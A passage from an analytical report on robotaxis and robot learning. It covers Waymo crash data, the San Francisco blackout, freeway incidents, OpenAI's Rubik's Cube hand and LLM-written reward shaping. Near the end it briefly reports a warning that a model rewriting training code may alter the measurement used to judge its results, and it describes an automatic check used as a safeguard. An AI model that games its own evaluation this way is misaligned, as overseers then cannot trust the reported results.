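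Waymo calculated these figures itself, but outsiders can check much of the calculation. It counts its crashes using reports that federal regulators require, and it publishes a list of them. It takes the human rate from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same cities, then weights it toward the areas where its cars drive most, since some parts of a city are more dangerous than others. It also raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would be smaller, but still about 74%.

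The independent study found a smaller advantage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes per mile in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS researchers read the description of each driverless crash to decide whether it qualified. According to Smart Cities Dive, the rates for 2021 to 2024 were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The Waymo rate is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles.

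The results varied widely between cities. Carrier Management gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but a rate 4% higher than human drivers' in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes for San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures can be right, because IIHS included crashes without injuries and covered an earlier period, while Waymo counted only injury crashes and weighted the human rate by area.

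Both studies support the claim that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates. They are weaker evidence about general skill, because every mile was inside an area that Waymo had prepared. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars had the most problems in 2026.

### What it takes to open a city

Waymo operated in 15 American cities by November 2026, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) counts 13 operating areas, perhaps because it groups neighbouring cities differently. *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (UA.News) cites a company figure of more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, when Waymo served only a few markets.

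*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing that Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. The cars had no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove.

Waymo now expands quickly. In September 2026 it began opening its robotaxi service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the same time (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The next month it added nearly 250 square miles across five existing areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It could hardly expand this fast if it had to learn each city from scratch.

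Waymo's injury figures also suggest that much of the driving skill carries over from city to city.

| City | Driverless miles to June 2026 (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
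| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Waymo's crash rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five cities, and it isn't clearly higher where the cars have driven least. If the cars relied mainly on long practice in each place, the rate should be higher in Austin and Atlanta than in Phoenix. The evidence is weak, because Atlanta's rate is based on about seven crashes and Waymo had prepared all five cities before it removed the drivers.

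It is harder to establish whether opening a city takes less work than it used to. Waymo has more money, cars and staff than it had in 2024, so it could open cities faster even if each one took as many hours of work as before. El Español reports that recent funding helps Waymo cover the costs of urban mapping, which suggests that mapping is still not trivial. Paoletto describes an expansion process that still includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. Adding a suburb to an existing service area is also easier than starting in a new city, because the depot, the staff and most of the local road rules are already in place.

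Opening dates also depend on regulators, who can delay a service for reasons unrelated to how well the car drives. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, received protests from two San Diego transit bodies over a request by Waymo and had the company add information about rider safety during disruptions (CPUC, 2026).

Waymo now opens in many places at once, so the work per city has probably shrunk, but the opening dates don't show by how much. To measure it, Waymo would have to compare the hours of mapping, supervised driving and software changes that Denver took with the hours Phoenix took. A large drop would be strong evidence that learned skill is replacing preparation. If the hours have stayed about the same, Waymo has become better at organising the preparation, which is valuable but is little evidence that the car has become more skilled.

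### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened nearly a third of San Francisco, including many of its traffic lights. A dark signal is the kind of mismatch between map and street that would have made Google's old car hand control to its operator. Waymo said in its first account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 of them.

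The trouble came from the software's requests for help at some dark junctions, where it asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go and the car waited for the answer. In a filing to the state commission, Waymo (2026) reports that the cars had no notable problems with the dark signals for the first few hours after noon. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

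A staff of remote workers can be large enough on every ordinary day, when cars run into trouble at different times, and still be far too small in a blackout, when they all need help at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 cars each need help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. Seven workers, all fully busy, could just keep up. If every car needs help every five minutes instead, it takes 80 workers.

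According to Waymo's filing, 829 cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. KQED seems to have confused stops with cars when it reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that the state's definition can include cars that didn't need help.

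The city's account is less favorable to Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, identifies 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire unit on its way to an active fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, most of it on hold.

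Reports to the city were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. The suspension stopped new rides but didn't clear the cars that were already stuck. Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency workers moved a car, while the city documented at least four. The city cautions that its records undercount the problem because its staff had more urgent things to do than write reports. It also says it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

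Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed an "operational management failure" rather than the cars' software. The later filings mostly support him, since the cars recognised the dark signals and usually crossed the junctions. But the number of requests for help depends on the software, and cars that could judge every dark junction themselves would not have needed human help there. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that mobile networks also failed, which could cut cars off from remote staff no matter how many were on duty, though Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests.

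According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in the right order. That is difficult for a remote worker who deals with one car at a time.

Waymo has since added an automatic alert for its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives cars there more context so they ask less often. A human driver who reaches a dark signal can usually see that the shops and street lamps are dark too, and infer that the power is out. Waymo's cars now receive that information from outside, as Kiva's robots did with the electrician's cherry picker. The fix may work very well, but it improves the interface more than the car's skill.

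Waymo also said it had revised its emergency procedures and improved staffing for major incidents, though at a city hearing in March 2026 its representatives could not say how many people it had added. One dispatcher had waited on the hotline for 53 minutes in December. KQED reports that from July 2026 a state law required companies to connect emergency workers with a human operator within 30 seconds.

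### Construction zones on the freeway

Freeway construction caused a different kind of failure. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California's freeways. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

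Waymo had tried to fix the problem before the November incidents. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, after its software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) notes that the federal recall report described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. Waymo says the Highway 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions and calls the episodes largely isolated.

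In one respect, these incidents are worse than the handovers that Autor described. When Google's car detected that the street differed from its map, a person took over. When a car enters a closed work zone, its software has either missed the difference or misinterpreted it, so it never sends the request that remote staff need before they can help.

The incidents also show how much of the driving software is common to all of Waymo's cities. Waymo had to suspect the fault in every city because the same software drives in all of them, whereas a poor map of Burlingame would not have been a reason to stop freeway driving in Miami. Sharing software lets a new city benefit from everything learned in the earlier ones, but it also spreads mistakes to every city.

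### Does a small service area show a lack of skill?

The edge of Waymo's service area is weak evidence of the limit of what its cars can do, because skill is only one of the things that set the boundary. A company also needs permission to operate, depots for charging and cleaning, and enough customers to pay for the cars. According to Waymo's filing, access to airports usually depends on permits and contracts with the airport authority. Waymo also has good reason to keep its cars out of places where they would probably manage but where it hasn't tested them.

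Sometimes the limits on where driverless cars operate do reflect the cars' skill. Until November, only five of Waymo's 13 operating areas had freeway service, by Aguilar Prieto's count, and the DMV requires proof that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before freeway service can return in California. In its January filing, Waymo had opposed a rule that would require operators to attest to new test driving when they expand to, for example, another type of road, arguing that established operators had already shown their on-road experience. The freeway incidents weaken that argument, since years of city driving evidently did not prepare the cars for every situation on a freeway.

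A large service area would also be weak evidence of general skill. A company with enough money could map every street in the country, and its cars might still be unable to drive on an unmapped one. Separating the car's skill from the company's preparation would require testing a Waymo in a city it had no map of and counting how often a safety driver had to step in. Wayve's tests are designed this way and Waymo's commercial service is not, so even a large lead as a taxi company would not settle whether Waymo's car has more general skill than Wayve's.

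### Human drivers need prepared roads too

Waymo has reached its present size mainly on streets built for human drivers. This counts against Floridi's claim that driverless vehicles get around because their surroundings have become more suitable for them. Lanes, signs and signals help human drivers too, so it would be unfair to treat them as special help for Waymo. Waymo's preparation is mainly in the software and the map.

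Extra engineering here means whatever Waymo needs and a human driver doesn't. A visitor can rent a car in San Francisco and drive it tolerably within minutes, without a centimetre-level map or remote staff to consult. Waymo's cars need both, although with them they probably crash less often than the visitor would. Waymo pays for the map largely city by city, but it pays for the remote staff for as long as the cars run.

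The power cut allows a rough comparison of how human drivers and Waymo's cars cope when the engineering they both rely on, here the traffic signals, fails. Human drivers did badly too. Traffic jammed across the city, police had to direct cars by hand at some junctions, and officials advised people to stay home. But people could still edge forward, wave each other through or pull over for an ambulance without asking anyone. Some of Waymo's cars could not, and the company had to withdraw its service for the evening.

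Construction zones are a harder case for Waymo because crews still prepare them for drivers, putting out cones, signs and lights so that people who have never seen the site can get past safely. A passenger whose Waymo drove through a work zone in May told CBS News that there had been construction signs and lights. Most human drivers understand such signals without having practised at that site, and Waymo will have to show that its cars can do the same before California lets them back on the freeway.

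## A robot hand trained in simulation

To operate in a city, Waymo prepares a map and a remote staff, which its cars still use while driving. A robot trained in a simulator can depend just as heavily on preparation, but people do most of it before the robot starts work. The best-documented example is a robot hand that OpenAI trained to turn a Rubik's Cube.

OpenAI says the project began in May 2017 and that a simulated hand could solve the Rubik's Cube by July. A year later, the real hand could manipulate only a solid block. It solved the cube in October 2019, about 27 months after the simulated hand did.

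### What the hand learned

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand that had been around for 15 years. A standard program, the Kociemba solver, worked out the moves and the hand received them one at a time, so the hand did not learn how to solve the puzzle. Each move was either a quarter turn of the top face or a "flip", which brings a different face to the top. The team had found the top face far easier to turn than the others, so the hand flipped the cube before turning any other face.

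The control network learned to move 20 joints, about 12 times a second, so that the fingers carried out each step without dropping the cube. This is hard because a face that is slightly out of line locks the neighbouring faces, and because the hand hides much of the cube from the cameras.

The team also made the cube easier to sense. The hand worked in a cage with three cameras, and a motion-capture system tracked lights in the hand's fingertips. In most experiments, the cube also contained sensors. The team took a Bluetooth toy that registered only quarter turns and replaced its electronics to measure the angle of each face to within about 5 degrees. For the camera-only experiments, they cut a corner out of each centre sticker, because an uncut square sticker looks the same after every quarter turn.

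People designed the scoring as well. During training, the network gained points for getting closer to the current goal, gained 5 more for reaching it and lost 20 for dropping the cube. An attempt ended when the cube fell, time ran out or the network reached 50 goals in a row.

### Randomised simulation

No simulator matches reality exactly, and RL can produce a network that relies on the simulator's quirks. OpenAI dealt with this partly by recording how the real fingers moved and adjusting the simulated joints to match. This raised the average number of face turns on a simplified cube from 4.8 to 14.3, with ten trials for each average. The team also bevelled the edges of the simulated cube's pieces, because sharp edges made the faces lock too easily.

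To handle the remaining mismatch, they used domain randomisation, which means training in many simulated worlds that differ in properties such as friction, weight and lighting. A network that copes with all of them has a good chance of coping with the real world as one more variation. For the network that judged the cube's orientation from camera images, randomisation raised the error in simulation from 4 to 6.5 degrees but cut the error on real images from 129 to 7.8 degrees, which made the network usable outside the simulator.

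In OpenAI's earlier work with the block, people chose how widely each property should vary, and the tuning took months. Akkaya and colleagues automated this with a method called automatic domain randomisation, which gives every property a lower and an upper limit. For the control network, both limits start at the value measured on the real robot, so the simulation doesn't vary at first. During training, the software repeatedly sets one property to one of its limits, draws the others at random from their ranges, and counts how many goals the network reaches. Once it has 240 results for a limit, it averages them. If the average is at least 20 goals, the software moves the limit outward by a small step, and if it is 10 or fewer, it moves the limit back in. By the end, the simulated cubes ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres across and from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres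 per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth.

The hand needed about 13,000 years of simulated practice, which took several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines. OpenAI says children take several years to gain the dexterity to solve a cube with one hand.

The control network also had a short-term memory and improved during a trial. In simulation, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the team wiped the memory, the flips slowed down and then sped up again. A small second network could predict from the memory's contents, with more than 80% accuracy, whether the current cube was larger or smaller than average. The hand was therefore learning during the trial, but only about the physics of the cube it was holding, while doing the same task it had practised for 13,000 simulated years.

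### How often it worked

To test the hand, the team gave it a solved cube and had it carry out a fixed scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube and easier to set up. The scramble took 26 quarter turns and 17 flips, or 43 steps in total. The team also counted how often the hand completed the first 22 steps. They ran ten trials of each version on the real robot.

| Training | How the robot sensed the faces | Average steps completed | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
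|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by people, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Widest automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Widest automatic ranges, months | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The success rates for the full scramble are low partly because it is long. If the hand had a 97% chance of getting each step right, it would complete 22 steps about half the time and 43 steps about a quarter of the time, which is close to the best version's results. One of that version's attempts failed after 42 steps. Almost every cube can be solved in fewer than 26 quarter turns, so the success rate for a typical cube should be between 20% and 60%.

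The table is weak evidence for automatic randomisation, because the best versions also had far more training. The block-turning task allows a fairer comparison because training time was equal. In that task, the hand averaged 2.7 goals with randomisation ranges set by people and 13.3 with ranges set automatically.

When Akkaya and colleagues ran their 2018 block-turning network again on the updated hand, its average fell from 18.8 goals to 4.0. They presume that changes to the hardware and the simulation caused the drop. The hand was still the same model in the same laboratory, so the old network had depended closely on the setup people had tuned it for. Automatic randomisation reduced that dependence, but the system still needed a good model of the hand, a simulated cube, a scoring rule and a cage full of sensors.

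### The dispute over what OpenAI had shown

OpenAI titled its announcement "Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand", and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI research, objected within days. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) reports that Marcus called the work impressive but mischaracterised. His main complaint was that a ready-made algorithm had solved the puzzle. He also pointed to the low success rate on hard scrambles, the modified hand and cube, and the lack of tests with other objects. He suggested "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning" as a better title.

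According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said he was saddened by "all the bad faith criticism". Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University called the research interesting and the press release "weapons-grade". Some of the coverage was badly wrong. The Washington Post reported in a headline that the hand had learned to solve the cube on its own, "Just Like A Human". The Next Web wrote that the hand had more than 10,000 hours of simulated practice, but the figure in the paper is about 13,000 years.

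Marcus said that without sensors in the cube the hand had never completed the hardest scramble, and Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI's head of robotics, replied, "Not true Gary." The published table supports Marcus, showing no successes in ten trials. But a hand with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten about one time in nine, so Zaremba may have known of successes outside the published test. He conceded that the results without sensors were weaker and blamed the vision system. The 60% and 20% success rates in OpenAI's announcement came from trials with sensors in the cube.

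Marcus was right that the hand hadn't worked out the puzzle, but OpenAI had named the solver program in its announcement, and such programs were not new. His point about other objects is much more relevant to general skill. The team had tested the hand by putting a rubber glove on it, tying some of its fingers together, and poking the cube with a plush giraffe. The hand could still turn and flip the cube in all of these conditions, although the team did not measure how often it succeeded. These tests show that the hand could do a familiar task under unfamiliar conditions, but not that it could do a new task.

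TechTalks' *Reinforcement learning helped robots solve Rubik's Cube* (2019) asked how long the hand would need to learn to roll a pair of meditation balls. The closest evidence is OpenAI's own history. Its robotics team had a hand that could turn a block, which had left the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling "kind of amazed", according to MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*. The team needed another 15 months to move from the block to a cube of similar size with faces that turn. Some of that time went into tools that would help with later tasks, but 15 months is still long for a second task with the same hand.

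### Shaping as a two-level problem

The scoring rule, the limits on each attempt and the choice of what the network could sense are examples of environment shaping. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, argue that this work is the main bottleneck in applying RL to robots. Most of the successes they review, including walking robots, racing drones and dexterous hands, used the same general-purpose learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Engineers often leave its settings unchanged and work on the training environment instead.

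Their formal account separates three kinds of environment. Suppose a robot has to unload dishwashers. Engineers can't write down every dishwasher it might meet, so they build some examples in a simulator. They start their design from some of these, the reference environments, and keep the others as test environments for judging the result. Training directly in the reference environments usually fails, because a robot that moves at random almost never puts a plate away and so gets no reward to learn from. The engineers therefore modify the reference environments until learning works, and the modified versions are the shaped environments.

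Park and colleagues write the whole process as one problem inside another:

Outer problem: choose f to maximise J(π\*; E_test)

Inner problem: find the π\* that maximises J(π; E_shaped), where E_shaped = f(E_ref)

E_ref, E_shaped and E_test are the reference, shaped and test environments. The shaping function f represents all the engineers' changes. A policy, π, is a rule that turns what the robot senses into actions, and J(π; E) is its score in environment E. In the inner problem, the RL algorithm searches for the policy with the highest total reward in the shaped environment, counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. The best policy it finds is π\*. In the outer problem, the engineers start with no shaping, check how π\* does in the test environments, revise f and train again, repeating this until the result is good enough.

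The outer problem uses the score in the test environments, which have no shaping. This matters because shaping can change the task by accident. If a robot gets points for moving its hand toward a plate, it may learn to hover beside the plate, which would score well in the shaped environment and badly in the test.

Park and colleagues describe the test environments as held out, but people use the test scores to revise f. After enough rounds, the shaping may suit those particular dishwashers rather than dishwashers in general. Park and colleagues do not discuss this weakness. A proper held-out test would need another set of environments that nobody looked at until the end.

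### Removing the shaping one piece at a time

To measure how much the shaping contributes, Park and colleagues used three tasks from IsaacGymEnvs, a set of simulated robot tasks. In one, an Allegro robot hand turns an object. In the other two, a humanoid and a four-legged robot called Anymal learn to move around. The researchers removed one type of shaping, trained a new policy, and scored it in an environment with no shaping. Higher is better in every column. Anymal's scores are negative, so its best scores are those closest to zero.

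| Change to the training environment | Allegro hand | Humanoid | Anymal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all shaping in place) | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Raw actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Raw observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| No early termination | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Single starting state | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Single goal state | 141,155 | – | −2,516 |

With a sparse reward, the robot scores only for reaching the engineers' final goal, not for progress toward it. Raw actions command the motors directly, without a controller that turns a target position into the right force. With raw observations, the network receives everything in the simulator's memory instead of a short list of useful quantities. This cut the hand's score by about 95%, even though no information was missing, because the network had too much to sort through.

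Different robots needed different help, which suggests that no single training setup will work for every robot. The humanoid kept about 70% of its score with a sparse reward, while the hand learned nothing. With raw actions, the hand kept more than half of its score, while the humanoid almost completely failed.

Some shaping made the score worse, most of all for the hand, which scored almost four times as high with a single goal state. The most likely reason is how Park and colleagues scored it. In their scheme, an environment without shaping keeps the goal at its default. A hand that practises only that goal is training for exactly the test it will take, while the hand with full shaping also practises many orientations that the test never requires. If so, the score of 141,155 comes from a hand trained only for an easier task, and it would probably do worse on a different orientation. Anymal's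 small gain from a single starting state may have the same cause. Similarly, OpenAI's camera network had its lowest error in simulation when it trained without variety, but its results on real images were then useless.

The explanation doesn't cover Anymal, which did far worse with a single goal. Its goals are commands to move at certain speeds, so a range of them may include easy ones that help it learn the hard ones. Engineers who train fast-running robots start with slow commands for that reason.

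Early termination means ending an attempt as soon as it has clearly failed, for example when the robot falls over. Park and colleagues write that it significantly improved training in all three tasks. Their table supports this for the hand and the humanoid, but Anymal scored −43 without early termination and −45 with it. They give a single number for each case and don't show how much it would vary between training runs, so the Anymal result is best read as no effect.

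They also tried improving one type of shaping at a time, keeping the best option for each before moving on to the next. In all three tasks the search could get stuck at a mediocre design that could be improved only by changing two to four types of shaping at once. An engineer who has found good rewards for one set of observations may have to start over when the observations change.

### Language models take over the shaping

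Rewards, observations and actions are all defined in code, so a language model can write them. Eureka, a system from 2023, has a model write several reward functions, trains a policy with each, and shows the model the best one before asking for more. Park and colleagues extended Eureka to other types of shaping, using GPT-4 to write 16 candidates in each of five rounds for the Anymal task. On that task, a score of 1 would mean that the robot followed its commands perfectly.

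| What GPT-4 designed | Score with GPT-4's design | Score with the human design |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.986 | 0.973 |
| Observations | 0.967 | 0.973 |
| Actions | 0.982 | 0.973 |
| Reward and observations | 0.196 | 0.973 |
| Reward and actions | 0.536 | 0.973 |
| Reward, observations and actions | No working code | 0.973 |

GPT-4 matched the human designers when it designed one part and people had done everything else. When it designed two parts together, the result was poor, and with three it produced nothing that ran. This fits the finding that the parts depend on each other.

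Newer models can do at least some of this joint design. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write both the observations and the reward. Their problem is nearly the same as Park's, except that they search only over a pair (φ, R), where φ turns the simulator's state into observations and R is the reward. Their system, LIMEN, keeps an archive of varied designs, has the model modify one, trains a policy on it and repeats this 30 times. The best designs succeeded 99%, 99% and 85% of the time on three grid puzzles of increasing difficulty. They succeeded 45% of the time on a simulated arm that had to follow a moving target, and 48% on a simulated four-legged robot that had to hold its position while being pushed.

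When the model could change only the reward, the success rate fell to 19% on the medium puzzle and 1% on the hard one. When it could change only the observations, the arm failed every time. Designing both together, which had made GPT-4's performance drop sharply, was the only approach that worked at least moderately on all five tasks. The tasks and search method differed from those used with GPT-4, so this doesn't prove that the newer model caused the improvement. Success rates on both robot tasks were still below 50%, and people supplied the simulator, the actions and the test of success.

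A single attempt at automated shaping is also unreliable. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) found that the average reward function a model proposed failed, so users had to run the process several times and keep the best one. Repeated runs are less of a problem than they would be with human engineers, because each complete LIMEN search cost only $3 to $11 in language-model fees.

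By 2026, researchers were letting models write most of the training setup and then testing the results on real robots. *HARBOR* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that writes the reward, the task environment and the training scripts. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, policies that HARBOR trained in three of its simulators succeeded in four to nine of ten trials on four real-robot tasks. Policies trained in a fourth simulator, MJLab, succeeded in zero to two of ten, mainly because the agents struggled to find physics settings that gave stable control. OpenAI's team had to solve a similar problem when it calibrated the simulated fingers.

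The survey reports that another system, RoboCoach, averaged 68% on four real-robot tasks, compared with 51% for reference policies prepared with a similar budget. *From Digital to Physical* (2026) describes tests in two laboratories, on robot arms with simple two-finger grippers and one camera each. This is a better result than Eureka's because the agent could revise more of the training code than just the reward, and the final test was physical.

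Robots have also improved quickly at dexterous tasks. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) reports that coding agents used a system called ENPIRE to train policies that succeeded 99% of the time on tasks such as organising a box of pins. ENPIRE lets the agents practise on the real robot, with a routine that resets the scene and checks the outcome. This avoids the gap between simulation and reality, but someone has to provide such a routine for each new task.

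Amazon's robotics researchers returned to simulation with *SimEX* (2026). Their coding agent runs experiments in a simulator until it has a set of reliable procedures, then gets 10 minutes on the real robot. They report that it learned to fold towels, scan barcodes and handle plates without any human demonstrations. In their view, the simulator only has to be a "roughly correct laboratory", not a close copy of the world. An agent that learns procedures can work with a cruder simulator, whereas OpenAI's team needed months of randomised practice because their network had to learn the fine movements.

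*CaP-X* (2026) reports a similar result with a small language model that learned by RL in simulation to write programs for a robot arm. On a real arm, its programs lifted a cube in 84% of trials and stacked cubes in 76%. The programs call ready-made tools for seeing and moving, which are the same in simulation and reality. OpenAI's experiment split the work the other way, with a ready-made program choosing the steps and the network learning to carry them out.

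*When the World Is the Test Suite* warns that when a model can rewrite a robot's training setup, one revision may change both the robot's behaviour and the measurement used to judge it. *RoboBuilder* (2026) shows one way to guard against this. Models including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra design robots and propose changes to the simulator, but the system accepts a simulator change only after an automatic check. The researchers built the robots and judged every real-world result themselves from videos.

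### Why backflips came before door handles

By 2025, videos of humanoid robots running, dancing and doing backflips were common. At a conference that December, Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, showed one of his robots skipping down a pavement and pointed out that it was interacting with nothing but the ground. Gordon (2025), in *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard*, reports that many robots still struggled to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. Stephanie Zhan of the investment firm Sequoia Capital connected this to an observation made in the 1980s by Hans Moravec and other computer scientists that computers did well on intelligence tests but failed at things small children could do.

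Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Robots are really advancing because they’re learning to think for themselves* that a backflip mostly requires controlling one's own body in free space. Park's account helps to show why that suits simulation. The manufacturer knows the robot's weight, joints and motors and can measure whatever it doesn't know. Flat ground is easy to model, and so is the difference between landing and falling. Randomisation handles the few remaining uncertainties well, such as friction and delays in the motors. A robot can practise the flip millions of times in a simulator without breaking anything, and when it performs the flip for a camera, the conditions are close to those it practised in.

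Engineers don't choose the door handles a robot will encounter. A handle may be a knob or a lever, stiff or loose, and the door may open either way. The robot has to find the handle by sight and keep correcting its grip as the handle moves and pushes back. To simulate this, engineers would have to model all of these differences, as well as the forces between the fingers and the metal. Even generating sensible starting positions can be difficult. Park and colleagues give the example of an overloaded dishwasher, where shifting the dishes at random in a simulator mostly leaves them stuck inside one another.

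Stairs fall in between, and the conference speakers probably made too much of them. Stairs vary, and a robot usually needs to see them, but they stay still and a simulator can generate any number of staircases. By 2024, Park and colleagues were already citing four-legged robots that had learned to do parkour and walk over rough terrain. To keep a simulated robot's feet from starting inside a rock, engineers placed it on a small flat area and let it walk onto the rough ground. This works well for walking but doesn't help with dishwashers.

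The speakers also had a commercial interest. Skild is developing a robot foundation model, one large network meant to control many kinds of robots, and Pathak said that robots that learn from experience can easily adapt to other tasks without the cost of reprogramming. But he and Zhan expected robots to spread through industry and "semi-structured" places such as hotels and hospitals before they reached private homes, so even these optimists expected a robot's surroundings to matter for some time.

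### Would automated shaping count as general skill?

Park and colleagues say many roboticists dream of describing a task in the evening and finding a trained robot in the morning. Even if the coding agents keep improving until this works for any task, each policy might still be a narrow specialist. A policy trained to turn cubes would not have learned to handle meditation balls, so the agent would have to set up a new simulation and train another policy.

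The robot's owner wouldn't much care, since each new task would need very little human work. The general skill would belong to the whole system, including the agent that builds the training environments, rather than to any one policy. People are arguably similar, in that a pianist can't play a new piece at once but knows how to practise it.

The amount of practice is harder to excuse. Chollet's measure counts experience no matter how easy it is to obtain, so a system that needs thousands of simulated years for each task would score badly even if it required no human effort. LIMEN's robot searches took only six or seven hours of computing, but each search trained dozens of policies from scratch. SimEX comes closer to learning from little experience, with 10 minutes on the real robot, though its agent had already experimented extensively in simulation.

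Simulated practice also requires a simulator that covers the task. An agent can write a reward for folding a towel if the simulator can represent cloth. If it can't, someone has to add cloth, and the next task may need liquids or wet soil. This work may eventually be finished, or the agents may learn to do it themselves. At present, the systems that do best on real robots rely on people to provide the robot, a test of success, and either a simulator or a way to reset the scene.

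A good experiment would give one of these systems 50 tasks its developers had never seen, in places they had not prepared, and record how many hours people worked and how much the robot practiced for each task. If the human hours fell close to zero and stayed there, automated shaping would have replaced most of the environment engineering. If the robot also came to need only about as much practice as a person, the system would have general skill in the full sense.

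## The dispute over robot training data

A robot that can't learn a task in a simulator can often learn it from recordings. Each recording must pair video with the commands that moved the robot's motors, so that the network can learn which movement suits what the cameras show. People usually make these recordings by controlling a robot remotely, which is called teleoperation. An operator moves a second copy of the robot's arms, or wears a headset and holds controllers, and repeats a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times.

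Roboticists disagree about whether one enormous collection of recordings could serve thousands of later tasks or every new task will need a few hundred demonstrations of its own. They also disagree about what the recordings must contain.

### The 100,000-year gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, converts two kinds of training data into time. For a vision-language model, which handles text and images, he takes the time a person would need to read or view all of its training data. For robots, he takes the hours they spent recording. He gives the figures in A3's *Ken Goldberg* (2025), a podcast interview:

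- Data for one of the largest vision-language models: 1.2 billion hours
- Robot data collected by the company Physical Intelligence: 10,000 hours
- Ratio: 1,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 120,000

Goldberg counts 10,000 hours as about a year of nonstop recording, so the shortfall is roughly 120,000 years, which he rounds to 100,000. Closing it would take that long only if robots kept recording one year of data per year, which Goldberg doesn't expect. In the interview he called the comparison somewhat naive, though he wasn't sure that general-purpose humanoids would arrive within ten years.

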